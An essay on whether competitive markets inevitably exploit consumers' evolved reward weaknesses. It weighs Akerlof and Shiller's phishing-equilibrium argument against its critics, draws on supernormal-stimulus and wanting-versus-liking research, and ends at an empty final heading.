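# Do competitive markets inevitably exploit consumers' evolved reward weaknesses?

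## Evolved rewards, competitive markets and what "inevitably" could mean

In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the Nobel-winning economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that the profit motive produces both much of what people want and a steady supply of tricks. In their view, a firm that doesn't exploit its customers' psychological weaknesses loses business to one that does, so competition pushes both toward manipulation. According to the Cato Institute's review, they use "phishing" to mean not just email fraud but getting people to do things that serve the phisher and not themselves.

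Here, "exploitation" means using a predictable weakness to earn revenue from a choice that buyers would reject if they were informed and had thought it over. People dispute this definition, and a later section discusses the dispute. Judging whether competition inevitably leads to exploitation also takes some biology and economics, and a decision about how strictly to interpret "inevitably".

### Cues and the benefits they once tracked

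Animals perceive tastes, colours and calls, not nourishment or safety as such, and natural selection favours those that pursue the signs that usually go with these benefits. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, describes how this fails. A species comes to rely on a few key stimuli to recognise an important kind of object, such as food or a mate. When its surroundings change, the animal may respond to something else that gives off the same stimuli, perhaps more strongly or in a new combination, without being that kind of object.

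Biologists call something a supernormal stimulus if it draws a stronger response than the natural thing does. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and a colleague, Perdeck, gave the classic demonstration in 1950. A herring gull chick normally pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent regurgitates food. Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked hardest at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looks very little like a gull.

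Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the test on a related species. Her 31 incubator-hatched chicks pecked at the rod about 21.7 times in 30 seconds, compared with 17.1 times for a card model of an adult's head. In another experiment, with 22 chicks, the difference between rod and head was not statistically significant. She suspected that the other models in that test, most of which shared several features with the rod, had raised the chicks' pecking overall.

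Exaggerating a cue also stops working past a point. Ross-Smith's chicks liked rods 3 to 4.5 millimetres thick and were less interested in rods of 10 millimetres. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that barn swallow parents brought less food when researchers played them the begging calls of cuckoo nestlings, though the researchers had expected them to bring more. Ross-Smith also found little support for Tinbergen's explanation of the gull chicks' preference, that the rod resembles a bill seen from below, and some support for the idea that it resembles the worms and small fish that chicks eat. She could not rule out that the preference is an accident of the chick's nervous system. So the claim that a cue "once tracked a benefit" is often an inference, and sometimes a weakly supported one.

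Animals mostly encounter supernormal stimuli that experimenters build, but humans can make their own, as the psychologist Deirdre Barrett observes in a passage quoted in *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction*. Sweet food and drink are an example. Sugar was scarce in the environments where mammals evolved their sweet receptors, and a sweet taste was a fair sign of food worth eating. A soft drink delivers far more sweetness than anything in those environments did. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007) reports that laboratory animals preferred intense sweetness to cocaine, and suggests, explicitly as speculation, that very sweet diets could override self-control in people.

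The appeal of variable winnings is less obvious. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, review experiments in which a cue followed by food half the time attracts rats more strongly than a cue always followed by food. One guess is that animals that kept pursuing unreliable food sources did better than those that gave up. A slot machine offers uncertain rewards all day and on average pays out less than the player puts in.

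The evidence for social approval is weaker. In a small group, the good opinion of others presumably brought help and protection. A count of likes from strangers resembles that good opinion but may bring neither. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026), a review, lists digital media with synthetic drugs and very palatable foods among things that overactivate the brain's reward circuits, but that listing does not show that social approval causes the effect.

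An evolved reward weakness is a tendency to want something because of a cue that once tracked benefit, which a product can now trigger without delivering the benefit. The definition includes the missing benefit because, as Cofnas argues, a mismatch between old traits and new surroundings can be harmless or even good. Mice have ways of escaping cats, for example, but they are better off in a house without cats, where those abilities go unused. The psychologist Steven Pinker's example of a superstimulus is strawberry cheesecake, which combines the sweetness of ripe fruit with the creaminess of nuts and meat. Yet many people enjoy cheesecake without regret, and *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* notes that researchers still disagree about whether seeking out superstimuli is maladaptive.

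### Wanting and liking

People may be strongly drawn to a product without enjoying it. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues thought wanting and liking were inseparable, and most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure.

His experiments on rats changed his mind. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, so their faces partly show what they like. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating, drinking or seeking any reward on their own, but they licked their lips as before when the experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder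 without making them like it more. Berridge concluded that dopamine drives "wanting", a pull triggered by cues, and that liking depends on something else. He keeps the quotation marks to distinguish this pull from ordinary desire, in which a person has a goal in mind and intends to reach it.

The human evidence comes largely from illness and addiction. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45 per cent of Parkinson's patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes become compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol disorder wanted alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

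In that last result, the drinkers still enjoyed alcohol, but their wanting had grown out of proportion to the enjoyment. This is a weaker and better supported claim than "addicts no longer like what they take".

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls disputes the division. In his theory, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), a single specification of a reward explains both the effort to get it and the feeling on receiving it. He still accepts that learned cues can drive approach behaviour through dopamine and that this contributes to addiction, so the disagreement is more about how the brain is organised than about whether cues can motivate behaviour.

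The distinction between wanting and liking matters for economics because economists habitually infer benefit from purchases. Hernandez (2016), in *Are you being taken for a phool?*, recalls the classroom example of a shopper who divides a fixed budget between strawberries and blackberries to be as happy as possible. A purchase is good evidence of benefit if shoppers behave like that. But if wanting and liking can differ, it is direct evidence only that the buyer wanted the thing when paying. Repeat purchases don't necessarily settle the matter, since people would also buy again if their wanting grew.

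*Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* points out that wanting and liking usually go together, but diverge for particular kinds of stimuli and in particular situations. Robinson and Berridge built their theory for a vulnerable minority. By their figures, 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted. Extending the theory from drug users to people buying crisps is an analogy, which may be a good one but needs its own evidence.

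### Reward weakness, ignorance and inattention

Three people might lose money on the same slot machine for different reasons. Ann thinks a machine that has not paid out for an hour is due to pay soon. Ben has not noticed that each press of the button stakes five coins instead of one. Carl knows the odds and the stake and has promised his family he will stop, but he feels the urge to play every time he walks past the lights.

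Ann lacks a fact, so explaining the odds might solve her problem. Ben already has the fact in front of him, so a larger display of the stake could be enough. Neither measure would help Carl much. He would do better with a route home that avoids the machine, or a casino that agrees to turn him away. Only Carl's problem is purely a reward weakness. One gambler may have all three problems, and a remedy that works on one can look like a failure because the other two remain.

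Robinson and Berridge describe real counterparts to Ben and Carl. They retell an older psychologist's story of explaining to a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke, until the visitor pointed out that the psychologist was smoking as he spoke. He had lit the cigarette without noticing. Their own theory describes people who feel intense urges "often despite a sincere desire to quit" and who would learn nothing new from more information. But craving also depends on circumstances. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, when they know they can't smoke, and begin to feel it as landing approaches.

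Akerlof and Shiller's "psychological phools" include more than people like Carl. The Cato Institute's review describes these phools as people whose cognitive limits lead them to misinterpret reality, which is closer to Ann's case. A finding about hidden fees, where buyers overlook a price, therefore cannot be assumed to apply to sugar or gambling.

Economists often discuss weak self-control as present bias, which means giving extra weight to what happens now and so later regretting or reversing the choice. Suppose a snack brings 6 units of pleasure today and 8 units of discomfort tomorrow, and a person counts everything after today at half its value. Today the snack looks worth having, because the pleasure counts as 6 and the discomfort as 4. If she had decided yesterday, she would have turned it down, because both effects would have been in the future and counted as 3 and 4. Her preference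 changed only because the snack was closer in time, since she had learned nothing new.

Cue-triggered wanting may be one cause of such reversals, since Robinson and Berridge describe it as coming in spurts when a person meets the cue. But reversals can also happen without a tempting cue, as when someone puts off filling in a tax form for weeks. An early deadline would help that person more than removing temptations.

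### Free entry and equilibrium

The economic half of the argument rests on the idea of equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing their own choice. Naked Capitalism's *Angling for Dollars* (2015) reproduces a passage in which Akerlof and Shiller illustrate this with supermarket checkouts. The queues are almost the same length because arriving shoppers join whichever looks shortest.

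A coffee cart owner clears 250 dollars a day after paying for beans, milk and the pitch, and could earn 150 in an ordinary job. No licence, patent or secret stops other people from setting up carts, so they do. Economists call this free entry. Customers spread out over more carts until each owner clears about 150, and then nobody has a reason to open another cart or close one. The 150 is a normal profit, just enough to keep the owner from doing something else. A competitive market here means one in which free entry holds ordinary sellers to about a normal profit.

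Then one owner finds that pastries placed at eye level beside the queue bring in another 30 dollars a day. The others copy her, or newcomers arrive hoping to make 180, and before long everybody sells pastries and clears 150 again. This happens whether customers are glad they bought the pastries or wish they hadn't. We can infer from a normal profit that entry is easy, but not that buyers are getting what they would choose on reflection.

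In an interview with the IMF (2015), Akerlof traced the book to conversations with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman some 25 years earlier. Kahneman told him that psychologists start from the idea that people are prone to error, and economists from the idea that someone will take any available profit. Akerlof and Shiller combine these ideas in what they call a phishing equilibrium, a state in which every profitable way of exploiting a weakness is already used by some firm.

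### Three readings of "inevitably"

A reader could take the conclusion in at least three ways, and they differ a great deal in strength.

- **The universal claim:** in every competitive market, firms exploit every weakness that buyers have.
- **The conditional claim:** under certain conditions, which the person making the claim must state, competition alone does not remove exploitation.
- **The existential claim:** some firms in some markets exploit some weaknesses.

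Parts of the book can be read as claiming that markets always exploit consumers' weaknesses. *Akerlof & Shiller, Phishing for Phools*, a review on Investing.com, quotes a line in which "every chance for profit more than the ordinary will be taken up". The reviewer in Econlib's *Phools and Their Money* thinks the book makes phishing equilibrium sound "pervasive and unavoidable". The review from the CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, qualifies the claim by saying that someone will always exploit irrational tendencies in the absence of regulation.

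The universal claim would be false if firms in a market with free entry could profitably and legally exploit a known weakness and none did. But in the passage that Econlib quotes, Akerlof and Shiller limit themselves to weaknesses that firms can "profitably" prime, so a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the opportunity cannot have been profitable. Used that way, the claim cannot be disproved. To test it, someone has to estimate what exploitation would earn, and what it would cost in lost customers or lawsuits, without first looking at whether firms do it. Even if firms do take up every opportunity, buyers may not end up worse off. *Phorced to phish* presents a game-theoretic model in which a phishing equilibrium can benefit consumers.

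The claim that competitive markets exploit consumers under certain conditions needs support from both formal models and observation. A formal model can show that exploitation survives free entry if, say, buyers cannot tell a fair offer from an unfair one before they pay. Only observation can show whether any actual market meets that condition. The most useful observations compare markets that differ in ease of entry, or follow one market as new firms arrive. Exploitation might fall, stay the same or increase as competitors enter, and each result would be evidence for or against a particular set of conditions.

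A single well-documented case is enough for the existential claim, but sales figures alone can't document one because they only show what people wanted when they paid. An investigator would also need some evidence of what buyers think when they are informed and calm, such as the limits they set for themselves in advance or what they do when leaving becomes easy. The case is relevant to competition only if other firms could have entered the market. Evidence that a casino with the only licence in town exploits its customers would support the existential claim but would not bear on the other two.

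## The phishing equilibrium argument, premise by premise

Akerlof and Shiller make their case mostly through stories. Without the stories, it has five steps:

1. People have predictable weaknesses that lead them into choices that do them no good.
2. Some of these weaknesses offer a seller more than a normal profit.
3. Newcomers are free to go after that profit.
4. So, sooner or later, some firm will exploit each such weakness.
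5. Firms that hold back lose out to firms that don't, so even scrupulous firms end up joining in.

Just as shoppers join the shortest supermarket queue, some investor will move into tricking people if it pays unusually well, so a profitable weakness should not stay unexploited for long. Kiplinger's *A Sucker Born Every Minute?* quotes the book's blunt claim that the free-market equilibrium "generates a supply of phishes for any human weakness".

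Akerlof and Shiller make a separate claim about firms that hold back. In *Nobel Laureate Economists Say Free Market Competition Rewards Deception and Manipulation*, an excerpt from their book, they write that even firms whose managers have "real moral integrity" will usually have to phish to survive. The reviewer in Washington Monthly's *The Invisible Scam* (2015) reads the book as a warning about market pressure, not a morality tale.

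### Which weaknesses count

A "phool" is anyone a seller successfully phishes, and Akerlof and Shiller divide phools into psychological and informational ones. Their main psychological phool is Mollie, a hotel reservations clerk in Las Vegas who plays slot machines until her money is gone. She knows she will lose, so her trouble is like Carl's in the previous section. Their informational phools include the shareholders of Enron, an energy company that booked an investment's expected profits as soon as it made the investment, and later turned to outright fraud.

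Enron's shareholders needn't have had any weakness, since an investor with perfect self-control and a good head for figures could have lost money by believing the false accounts. In his review of the book in The New York Review of Books, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests for this reason treating fraud and deception separately from the psychological cases, which are the only ones that have much to do with evolved rewards.

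Even there, somebody has to decide which choices are mistakes. Akerlof and Shiller say they can tell because people make decisions that "no one could possibly want". They cite a study of more than 120,000 people, mainly nurses, who gained an average of 3.35 pounds every four years. The researchers linked the gain to potato chips, French fries and sugary drinks, among other things. Akerlof and Shiller add that no one wants to be obese. But the people in the study chose potato chips on many separate occasions, not obesity itself, and a person might knowingly accept some extra weight in return for years of eating chips. The study links food to weight gain but doesn't show whether the participants would have refused the food on reflection.

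In his Econlib review, the economist Arnold Kling makes a similar complaint about the book's opening example, the bakery chain Cinnabon. Akerlof and Shiller describe how the company places its shops in airports and malls, where the smell will reach people who are likely to give in to it, and makes the calorie counts hard to find. Kling replies that everybody knows a cinnamon roll isn't health food. He wants an objective way to tell manipulating customers from satisfying them, which the book does not give him. In *A Phool and His Money*, the economist Tabarrok says he enjoys the unplanned purchases that supermarkets tempt him into and feels let down if he comes home without one.

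These objections succeed against the Cinnabon example but are much weaker against Mollie's. She attends Gamblers Anonymous, which is evidence that she herself rejects her gambling, so the example doesn't depend on anyone else's disapproval.

The definitions also vary. In *Fraud, Fools, And Financial Markets*, Shiller (2015) defines a phool as anyone who doesn't grasp how common and professional phishing is. Mollie, who understands slot machines perfectly well, might not be a phool by that definition. Naked Capitalism's reviewer found a third version in slides from 2013, where phishing is the "sophisticated, professional behavior of large organizations", which would exclude a lone con man.

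Akerlof and Shiller also want economists to treat the stories people tell themselves as a new variable. A smoker in the age of cigarette advertising might have thought of himself as a rugged cowboy. Sunstein doubts that this leads to falsifiable predictions. His worry is fair, because an economist could invent a story to explain almost any purchase after the fact. Sunstein would rather sort phools by their errors (overconfidence, inattention, present bias and so on), count them, and ask when companies can exploit each kind.

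### How much exploitation the argument predicts

Some consumer weaknesses may not be worth exploiting. Kling thinks that Akerlof and Shiller in effect assume perfectly inelastic demand, so victims keep buying at any price, and perfectly elastic supply, so tricksters keep entering the market as long as there is any profit. If both assumptions held, he says, the 1990s emails advertising penis enlargement would have left us all with empty bank accounts and shelves full of these products.

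The argument doesn't need assumptions that strong, but without them it predicts much less. Suppose 1,000 of a town's 100,000 residents would each lose 50 dollars a year to a certain scam, for a total of 50,000 dollars. If a scammer could earn 25,000 dollars in an ordinary job, the scam can support two scammers, and a third would earn more in an ordinary job. With two at work, the town is in a phishing equilibrium because no unusual profit remains, even though 99 per cent of its residents have lost nothing.

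So an economist could accept the phishing equilibrium and still think that exploitation is rare. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Book review* (2017), accepts that markets always contain some trickery and calls this the book's one big important idea. He complains that Akerlof and Shiller hardly ask what makes the amount larger or smaller, or how to measure it. The reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books, who is much more critical of the book, also points out that they never try to estimate how widespread consumers' misperceptions are.

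That reviewer also offers other explanations for several of Akerlof and Shiller's cases. Many health club members would pay less if they paid by the visit, which Akerlof and Shiller take as a sign of phishing. But a monthly pass makes each extra visit free, so a person might buy one to make herself go. Asking new members how often they expect to attend, and comparing their answers with the door records, would help to separate the two explanations. A member who bought the pass to motivate herself should not fall far short of the attendance she expected.

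### Some firms or all firms

The supermarket queue analogy supports the claim that some firms will exploit a profitable weakness, but not that all firms must. When the queues are equally long, shoppers do equally well in any of them. Likewise, if honest trade and trickery were two queues, they would be equally profitable in equilibrium, and an honest trader would have no reason to switch.

Honest firms lose out only if they sell to the same people as the exploiters. Suppose the coffee carts' customers do regret the pastries. Newcomers have brought each owner's daily profit back down from 180 dollars to 150. If profit falls in proportion to customers, each cart has lost a sixth of its customers. An owner who refuses to sell pastries now makes about 125 dollars from coffee alone, which is less than he could earn in a job, so he has to sell pastries or leave the business.

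He might survive if enough customers preferred a cart without pastries. Sunstein thinks markets may well divide this way, with sophisticated buyers avoiding the risky or expensive products that attract phools. Tabarrok says that once we drop the odd spelling and talk about fools, it is obvious that not everyone is one. Some people run up credit card debts they can't afford, but he says most borrowers use credit sensibly, to buy a car or a washing machine before they have saved the full price.

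In an interview with ProMarket, Shiller goes further than the book's "usually". When margins are thin, he said, "you as a business cannot not do these tricks", because a firm that experiments with honesty will go under. Asked whether competition was failing to weed out phishing, he replied that competition was making it stronger.

Thin margins explain why a firm can't afford to lose revenue, but not why being honest would reduce its revenue. It's also unclear how much better a firm with fat margins would behave. A monopolist can avoid manipulative tricks and stay in business, but one that cares only about money will use them anyway and keep the profits. On Shiller's account, competition takes away a firm's freedom to avoid these tricks. How much harm that does depends on how many firms would have avoided them if protected from competition, and he gives no evidence about this.

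The history of slot machines is more informative. The first ones sold chewing gum and cigars. Gambling versions appeared around 1893, and by 1899 the *Los Angeles Times*, quoted by Akerlof and Shiller, was reporting them in "almost every saloon". The argument predicts this kind of fast, nearly universal adoption in a trade with many small competitors. But this evidence doesn't show what happened to the few saloons without machines. If they did as well as the others, the pressure to install machines was weaker than Akerlof and Shiller suppose.

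They describe another pressure that has little to do with customers. Managers who refrain from exploiting people, they say, tend to be replaced by others with fewer scruples. But owners who want more profit could replace such a manager even if the firm were in no danger, and so could the owners of a monopoly. So the pressure would come from the profit motive, whether or not other firms could enter the market.

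### Credit ratings

Akerlof's most important example of competition doing damage is the credit rating, an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. In his IMF interview he says that the rating agencies built up their reputations over almost a century. Firms seeking ratings wanted accurate ones and did not go elsewhere after receiving a low one. Then finance became more competitive, and an agency that gave low ratings lost business. The public kept trusting the ratings while the agencies systematically overrated securities made from home loans. The crash of 2008 followed when people discovered this.

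Akerlof and Shiller call this "reputation mining", because the agencies were using up their established reputation for present income. According to the Cato Institute's review, they blame two changes in incentives. The agencies had once earned most of their income from book sales and small fees, but later the investment banks paid them for ratings. Most partners in the banks had also risked their personal fortunes if a client sued, until the banks sold shares to the public.

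In this case, unlike Mollie's, the victims and the paying customers were different people. The banks paid for ratings and got the high grades they wanted, and the investors who relied on those grades lost money. Competition for the banks' business could reward inflated ratings without anyone exploiting a weakness in the banks. The example shows that competition can corrupt a service when sellers pay for it and buyers rely on it. It is less relevant to someone who loses money because of her own impulses.

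Free-market critics blame the government instead. Thornton (2016), in a review essay also titled *Phishing for Phools*, points to international banking rules that let a bank hold more than twice as many assets on the same capital if the assets were highly rated. This gave some banks a reason to want highly rated securities whether or not the ratings were right. He adds that regulators required ratings from approved agencies, which kept new competitors out. Kling notes that many banks kept mortgage securities they had created, and concludes that the banks were mostly deceiving themselves.

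If Thornton is right about the approved agencies, the ratings business did not have free entry, so it wasn't a competitive market in the sense that matters here. Akerlof's account may still be true, because a bank needs only two or three agencies to play one against another, but it would then be evidence about rivalry among a few established firms. The section on reputation covers economists' later measurements of what happened to ratings when one agency faced a stronger rival.

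### Why nobody sells protection

Protecting people from tricks should also be an opportunity for profit. If a seller cheats his customers, a rival could win them over with an honest deal, so the reasoning that predicts tricksters would equally predict honest rivals.

Thornton thinks this is what happens. He says entrepreneurs undermine each other's tricks with brands, warranties and money-back guarantees, and buyers can consult *Consumer Reports* or Amazon's customer reviews. He makes fun of Shiller's example of tasting his cat's gourmet food and failing to detect the advertised turkey or duck. The cat, he says, can judge for herself. A maker of better cat food can win her over because she finds out at each meal what she is getting. A guarantee would help less for a slot machine player, who gets the machine she was expecting, or for an investor who can't tell that a bond is bad until the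 crash.

An example shows when protecting customers is profitable. Suppose that travel agents talk their customers into a worthless extra. The customer pays 10 dollars for it, and the agent keeps 6 after covering the time and effort of selling it. Since entry is free, agents make only a normal profit overall, so competition lowers the ticket price by 6 dollars. An honest agent who doesn't push the extra must charge 6 dollars more for the ticket.

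A customer who knows that he gives in to sales talk should go to the honest agent, since he pays 6 dollars more to avoid losing 10. If all customers were like him, honest agents would get all the business. But a naive customer expects to refuse the extra. He notices only that the honest agent's ticket is 6 dollars more expensive, so he goes to the pushy agent, buys the extra and ends up 4 dollars worse off than he needed to be. A strong-willed customer also goes to the pushy agent, but he refuses the extra and keeps the cheaper ticket, so the honest agent gets only the customers who know they give in.

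Honest agents might try to win over the naive customers by warning them, but a warned customer may take the cheap ticket and refuse the extra. The honest agent has then paid for the warning and gained nothing. Formal models of hidden charges describe this problem, called the curse of debiasing, in detail.

So the objection fails if most victims don't expect to become victims. But Mollie, the best-known victim in Akerlof and Shiller's account, does expect it, and she would presumably see the value of a casino that refused to let her play. They report that the map she drew of her life includes three separate places where she gambles, so if one turned her away, she could still go to the other two. All the casinos would have to refuse her to protect her, and no single firm can sell her that.

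Firms that sell protection can also betray the people they protect. Investors relied on rating agencies to warn them about bad bonds, and by Akerlof's own account this worked for most of a century. Thornton can fairly cite those decades as evidence that markets produce protectors. But the reputation the agencies earned by being honest later made their inflated ratings so profitable. In the ProMarket interview, Shiller welcomes online reviews as a new check on sellers but warns that people can manipulate them too.

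### Heroes and regulators

Akerlof and Shiller credit "heroes", people who act out of integrity and not for money, with keeping deception at a bearable level. The Cato Institute's review names several: Harvey Washington Wiley, the first head of the US Food and Drug Administration; Stuart Chase and Frederick Schlink, whose work led to what is now Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*; and the businesspeople who take part in Better Business Bureaus. It also names judges, who gradually softened an 1817 Supreme Court decision that left buyers to look out for themselves.

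Thornton thinks that private bodies such as Consumers Union and the Better Business Bureaus undermine the idea of a phishing equilibrium. He is only partly right. Bodies whose founders weren't seeking profit, as may be true of Chase and Schlink, don't count against a theory about profit seekers. But a shop may join a Better Business Bureau in the hope that a reputation for fair dealing will bring in customers, and this is profitable protection of the kind that Thornton describes.

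Social disapproval can also work without any firm behind it. The share of Americans who smoke has fallen by more than half, and Akerlof and Shiller attribute this to disapproval by others and by smokers themselves. Indoor smoking bans may also have helped, so it's hard to say how much of the fall was due to disapproval alone.

The heroes who resist phishing weaken the claim that exploitation is inevitable. In the excerpt, Akerlof and Shiller criticize "unregulated free markets" most harshly and accept that social norms limit exploitation. Kling says that competition, cultural norms and regulation together ensure that mostly decent firms survive. Neither side thinks competition alone is enough to prevent exploitation. They differ mainly over how much exploitation remains, and neither gives a figure.

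Regulators may need watching too. The Cato Institute's reviewer notes that Akerlof and Shiller admit drug companies can phish the Food and Drug Administration, because the agency gives them latitude in designing trials and reporting results. The reviewer complains that the two never explain how to prevent this. The complaint is serious by Akerlof and Shiller's own reasoning, since a company that can profit from misleading a customer may profit even more from misleading the official who protects millions of customers.

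### Conditions the argument leaves unproved

Economists have a theorem that states precisely what has to be true for free markets to work well, in the limited sense that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. In *Phishing for Phools*, another review that shares the book's title, Goldberg (2016) writes that Akerlof and Shiller suggest economics needs an equivalent theorem for real human beings. They don't supply one. Such a theorem would have to state as assumptions several things they take for granted, which are more likely to be true in some markets than in others.

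The argument requires that enough buyers either fail to foresee their own mistakes or foresee them but can't stop themselves. It also requires that buyers don't learn from experience, or that new ones keep replacing those who do. A restaurant beside a famous cathedral can serve bad food to tourists for decades because few of them ever come back, but a café that depends on the office next door would lose its customers.

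Exploiting people has to earn a firm more than it costs in lost customers, refunds and lawsuits. For exploiters to drive out honest firms, the two must also compete for the same customers, and those customers must compare them on something that exploitation improves, such as the advertised price.

Finally, the argument requires that it be hard to make a living by protecting people. A consumer magazine funded by subscriptions needs readers who believe they might be fooled, and there may be too few of them. If it takes money from the companies it reviews, it has the same incentive to flatter them that the rating agencies had with the banks.

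## When a consumer counts as exploited

Arnold Kling asked Akerlof and Shiller for an objective way to tell whether a seller is manipulating customers or satisfying them. Economists often infer from a purchase that the buyer benefits, which provides an objective test because it doesn't require guessing what customers think. But if an option counts as better simply because someone chose it, no free choice can be a mistake, and sellers can't exploit people by getting them to make one.

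*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes two ways of defending this answer. Some economists think that people have real objectives, which their choices reveal. On this view people can still make mistakes, because a hurried or confused choice may be a poor guide to their objectives. Other economists think choices deserve respect simply because they are choices, and their welfare economics has no concept of a mistake.

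To compare the alternatives, suppose Nora plays an online slot game every night and spends about 40 dollars each time. She enjoys it, but in the mornings she tells her sister that she wants to stop. When the site offers to limit her spending for free, she turns it down. Is the site exploiting her?

### Choices that hold in every setting

Bernheim and Rangel try to respect people's choices even when those choices are inconsistent. They separate the options from the conditions under which a person chooses, such as the time of day, the order of a list or the default. Under their rule, one option is better than another for a person if she never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the conditions. If her choice changes with the conditions, the two options stay unranked. They prove that these rankings never form a cycle, and that any rule that ranks more pairs must sometimes overrule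 a choice the person made.

Because of this caution, the rule often fails to identify which outcome is best for a consumer. A shopper might choose strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but leave with nothing when there are thirty. Bernheim and Rangel think one can argue that either outcome is best for him, and his choices don't show which one is.

The rule doesn't help Nora, because every choice she has made favours gambling, including her refusal of the limit, and what she tells her sister isn't a choice. If she started giving her sister her bank card on some mornings, her choices would conflict, and the rule would rank neither gambling nor stopping above the other. As long as every setting counts, nobody can use the rule to condemn any purchase, because the purchase itself is a setting in which the buyer chose the product.

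Akerlof and Shiller suggested that economics needs a theorem about market efficiency for real human beings, and Bernheim and Rangel had already proved one. If all choices count and firms maximise profit, there is no change to a competitive market's outcome that everyone would unambiguously choose, however strangely consumers behave. The theorem does little to refute the phishing equilibrium, because it holds largely as a result of how hard this standard for an improvement is to meet. Bernheim and Rangel say that a competitive market can fail consumers once we disregard some of their choices, so the dispute becomes which choices we should disregard.

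### Informed and undistracted choices

Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding settings in which people misunderstand what is on offer because they are not paying attention, have forgotten something relevant or wrongly forecast the consequences. For example, American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right, and nobody infers that they wanted to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice a mistake if it was made in one of these suspect settings and contradicts the person's choices in sound settings.

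The standard works well for people who lack or overlook a fact, but Nora knows the odds and the price. To call her evening choices suspect, we would need something like Bernheim and Rangel's account of addictive drugs, in which repeated use makes the brain mispredict reward when cues linked to the drug are present. Applying this account to slot games would extend it beyond drugs, though the extension is plausible because cue-triggered wanting can outgrow liking.

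Even then, the definition requires a sound choice that contradicts her evening choices, and when Nora was away from the game, she refused the limit. She may have refused because she expected to cut down without help. If she expects this every month and is wrong every month, her refusal also rests on a bad forecast. Without evidence of that pattern, this criterion gives no grounds for saying that she is making a mistake.

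### The long-run self

Economists who study present bias often judge people's choices by their long-run preferences, which are their preferences without the extra weight on the present. By this standard, choosing the snack in the first section is a mistake, because it looked worth having only on the day itself.

The long-run standard counts many more choices as mistakes than Bernheim and Rangel's rule does. Suppose someone can have 5 units of enjoyment tonight, 8.5 tomorrow or 16 the day after, and like the snack eater she counts enjoyment on any later day at half its value. If she could bind herself tonight, she would wait for the 16, which is worth 8 to her. But tomorrow she would take the 8.5, because the 16 would still count as only 8. She foresees this, so waiting is worth 4.25 to her tonight, and she takes the 5. By the long-run standard, she has lost 11 units. Bernheim and Rangel's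 rule, with every setting counted, doesn't rank the 16 above the 5, because she took the 5 when the 16 was available.

The weak point is siding with the planner. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people trust a choice made at a distance because temptation is absent. Others reply that we appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of us, and over-intellectualise it from afar. Asking people to choose between their choices doesn't settle the disagreement. If Nora had accepted a limit in the morning, that would only be another decision made at a distance.

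The long-run standard would at least let us measure Nora's excess. If she would plan on two evenings a week, the other five are excess. But our only evidence of such a plan is her remarks to her sister, and someone who saw her own weakness and wanted to control it would normally accept a free limit.

### Her own judgement, her regrets and her wellbeing

The economist Richard Thaler and Sunstein have argued for "nudges", small changes in how options are presented that leave people free to choose. Sugden quotes their aim of making choosers better off "as judged by themselves". This seems to answer Kling, since it doesn't rely on an outsider's values.

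Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, distinguishes between people who already have clear preferences, people who struggle with self-control, and people who would be content with either of two outcomes. In his example of the last group, which Collins (2018) reproduces in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, an employer automatically enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she has no wish to switch. If she had started in a more generous plan, she would have been just as happy to stay there.

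Sugden thinks that cases like this defeat the criterion, because we can't use preferences that depend on the context to decide which context to adopt (*Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3*, 2019, an outline of his reply). Sugden (2017) also argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of their criterion, and that *Nudge* would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one.

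Nora is content at night and unhappy in the morning, and both judgements are her own. Under Sunstein's self-control category, we would favour the morning judgement, but only after deciding that she has a self-control problem. Mary's case raises a worse difficulty, since a gambling site could get Nora so used to playing every night that her morning doubts stopped. She would then judge herself well off, and by that judgement the site would not be exploiting her, even though the site had produced it.

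Another possible test is whether buyers regret their choice afterwards. Regret is at least easy to observe, but it depends on luck as well as judgement. Nora may regret Tuesday, when she lost 60 dollars, and feel fine about Wednesday, when she won 30, although she made the same decision both times. Someone whose house didn't burn down may resent the cost of insurance that was worth buying. Asking Nora whether she regrets playing every night this year would be better, because the luck averages out. But her mood in the morning may still affect her answer, just as her excitement does at night.

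We could instead measure how people feel. If Nora rates her evenings at 8 out of 10 but her life at 5, and worries about money, she seems to be doing well by one measure and badly by another, and someone has to decide which question matters. In a separate paper, Bernheim argues that inferring wellbeing from choices and measuring it directly both involve serious conceptual difficulties.

So Nora is not making a mistake by Bernheim and Rangel's rule, but she may well be by the long-run standard. Her own judgement depends on when she makes it. Her remarks to her sister conflict with her refusal of the limit, and the criteria differ in how much weight they give to each.

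### Measuring the gap

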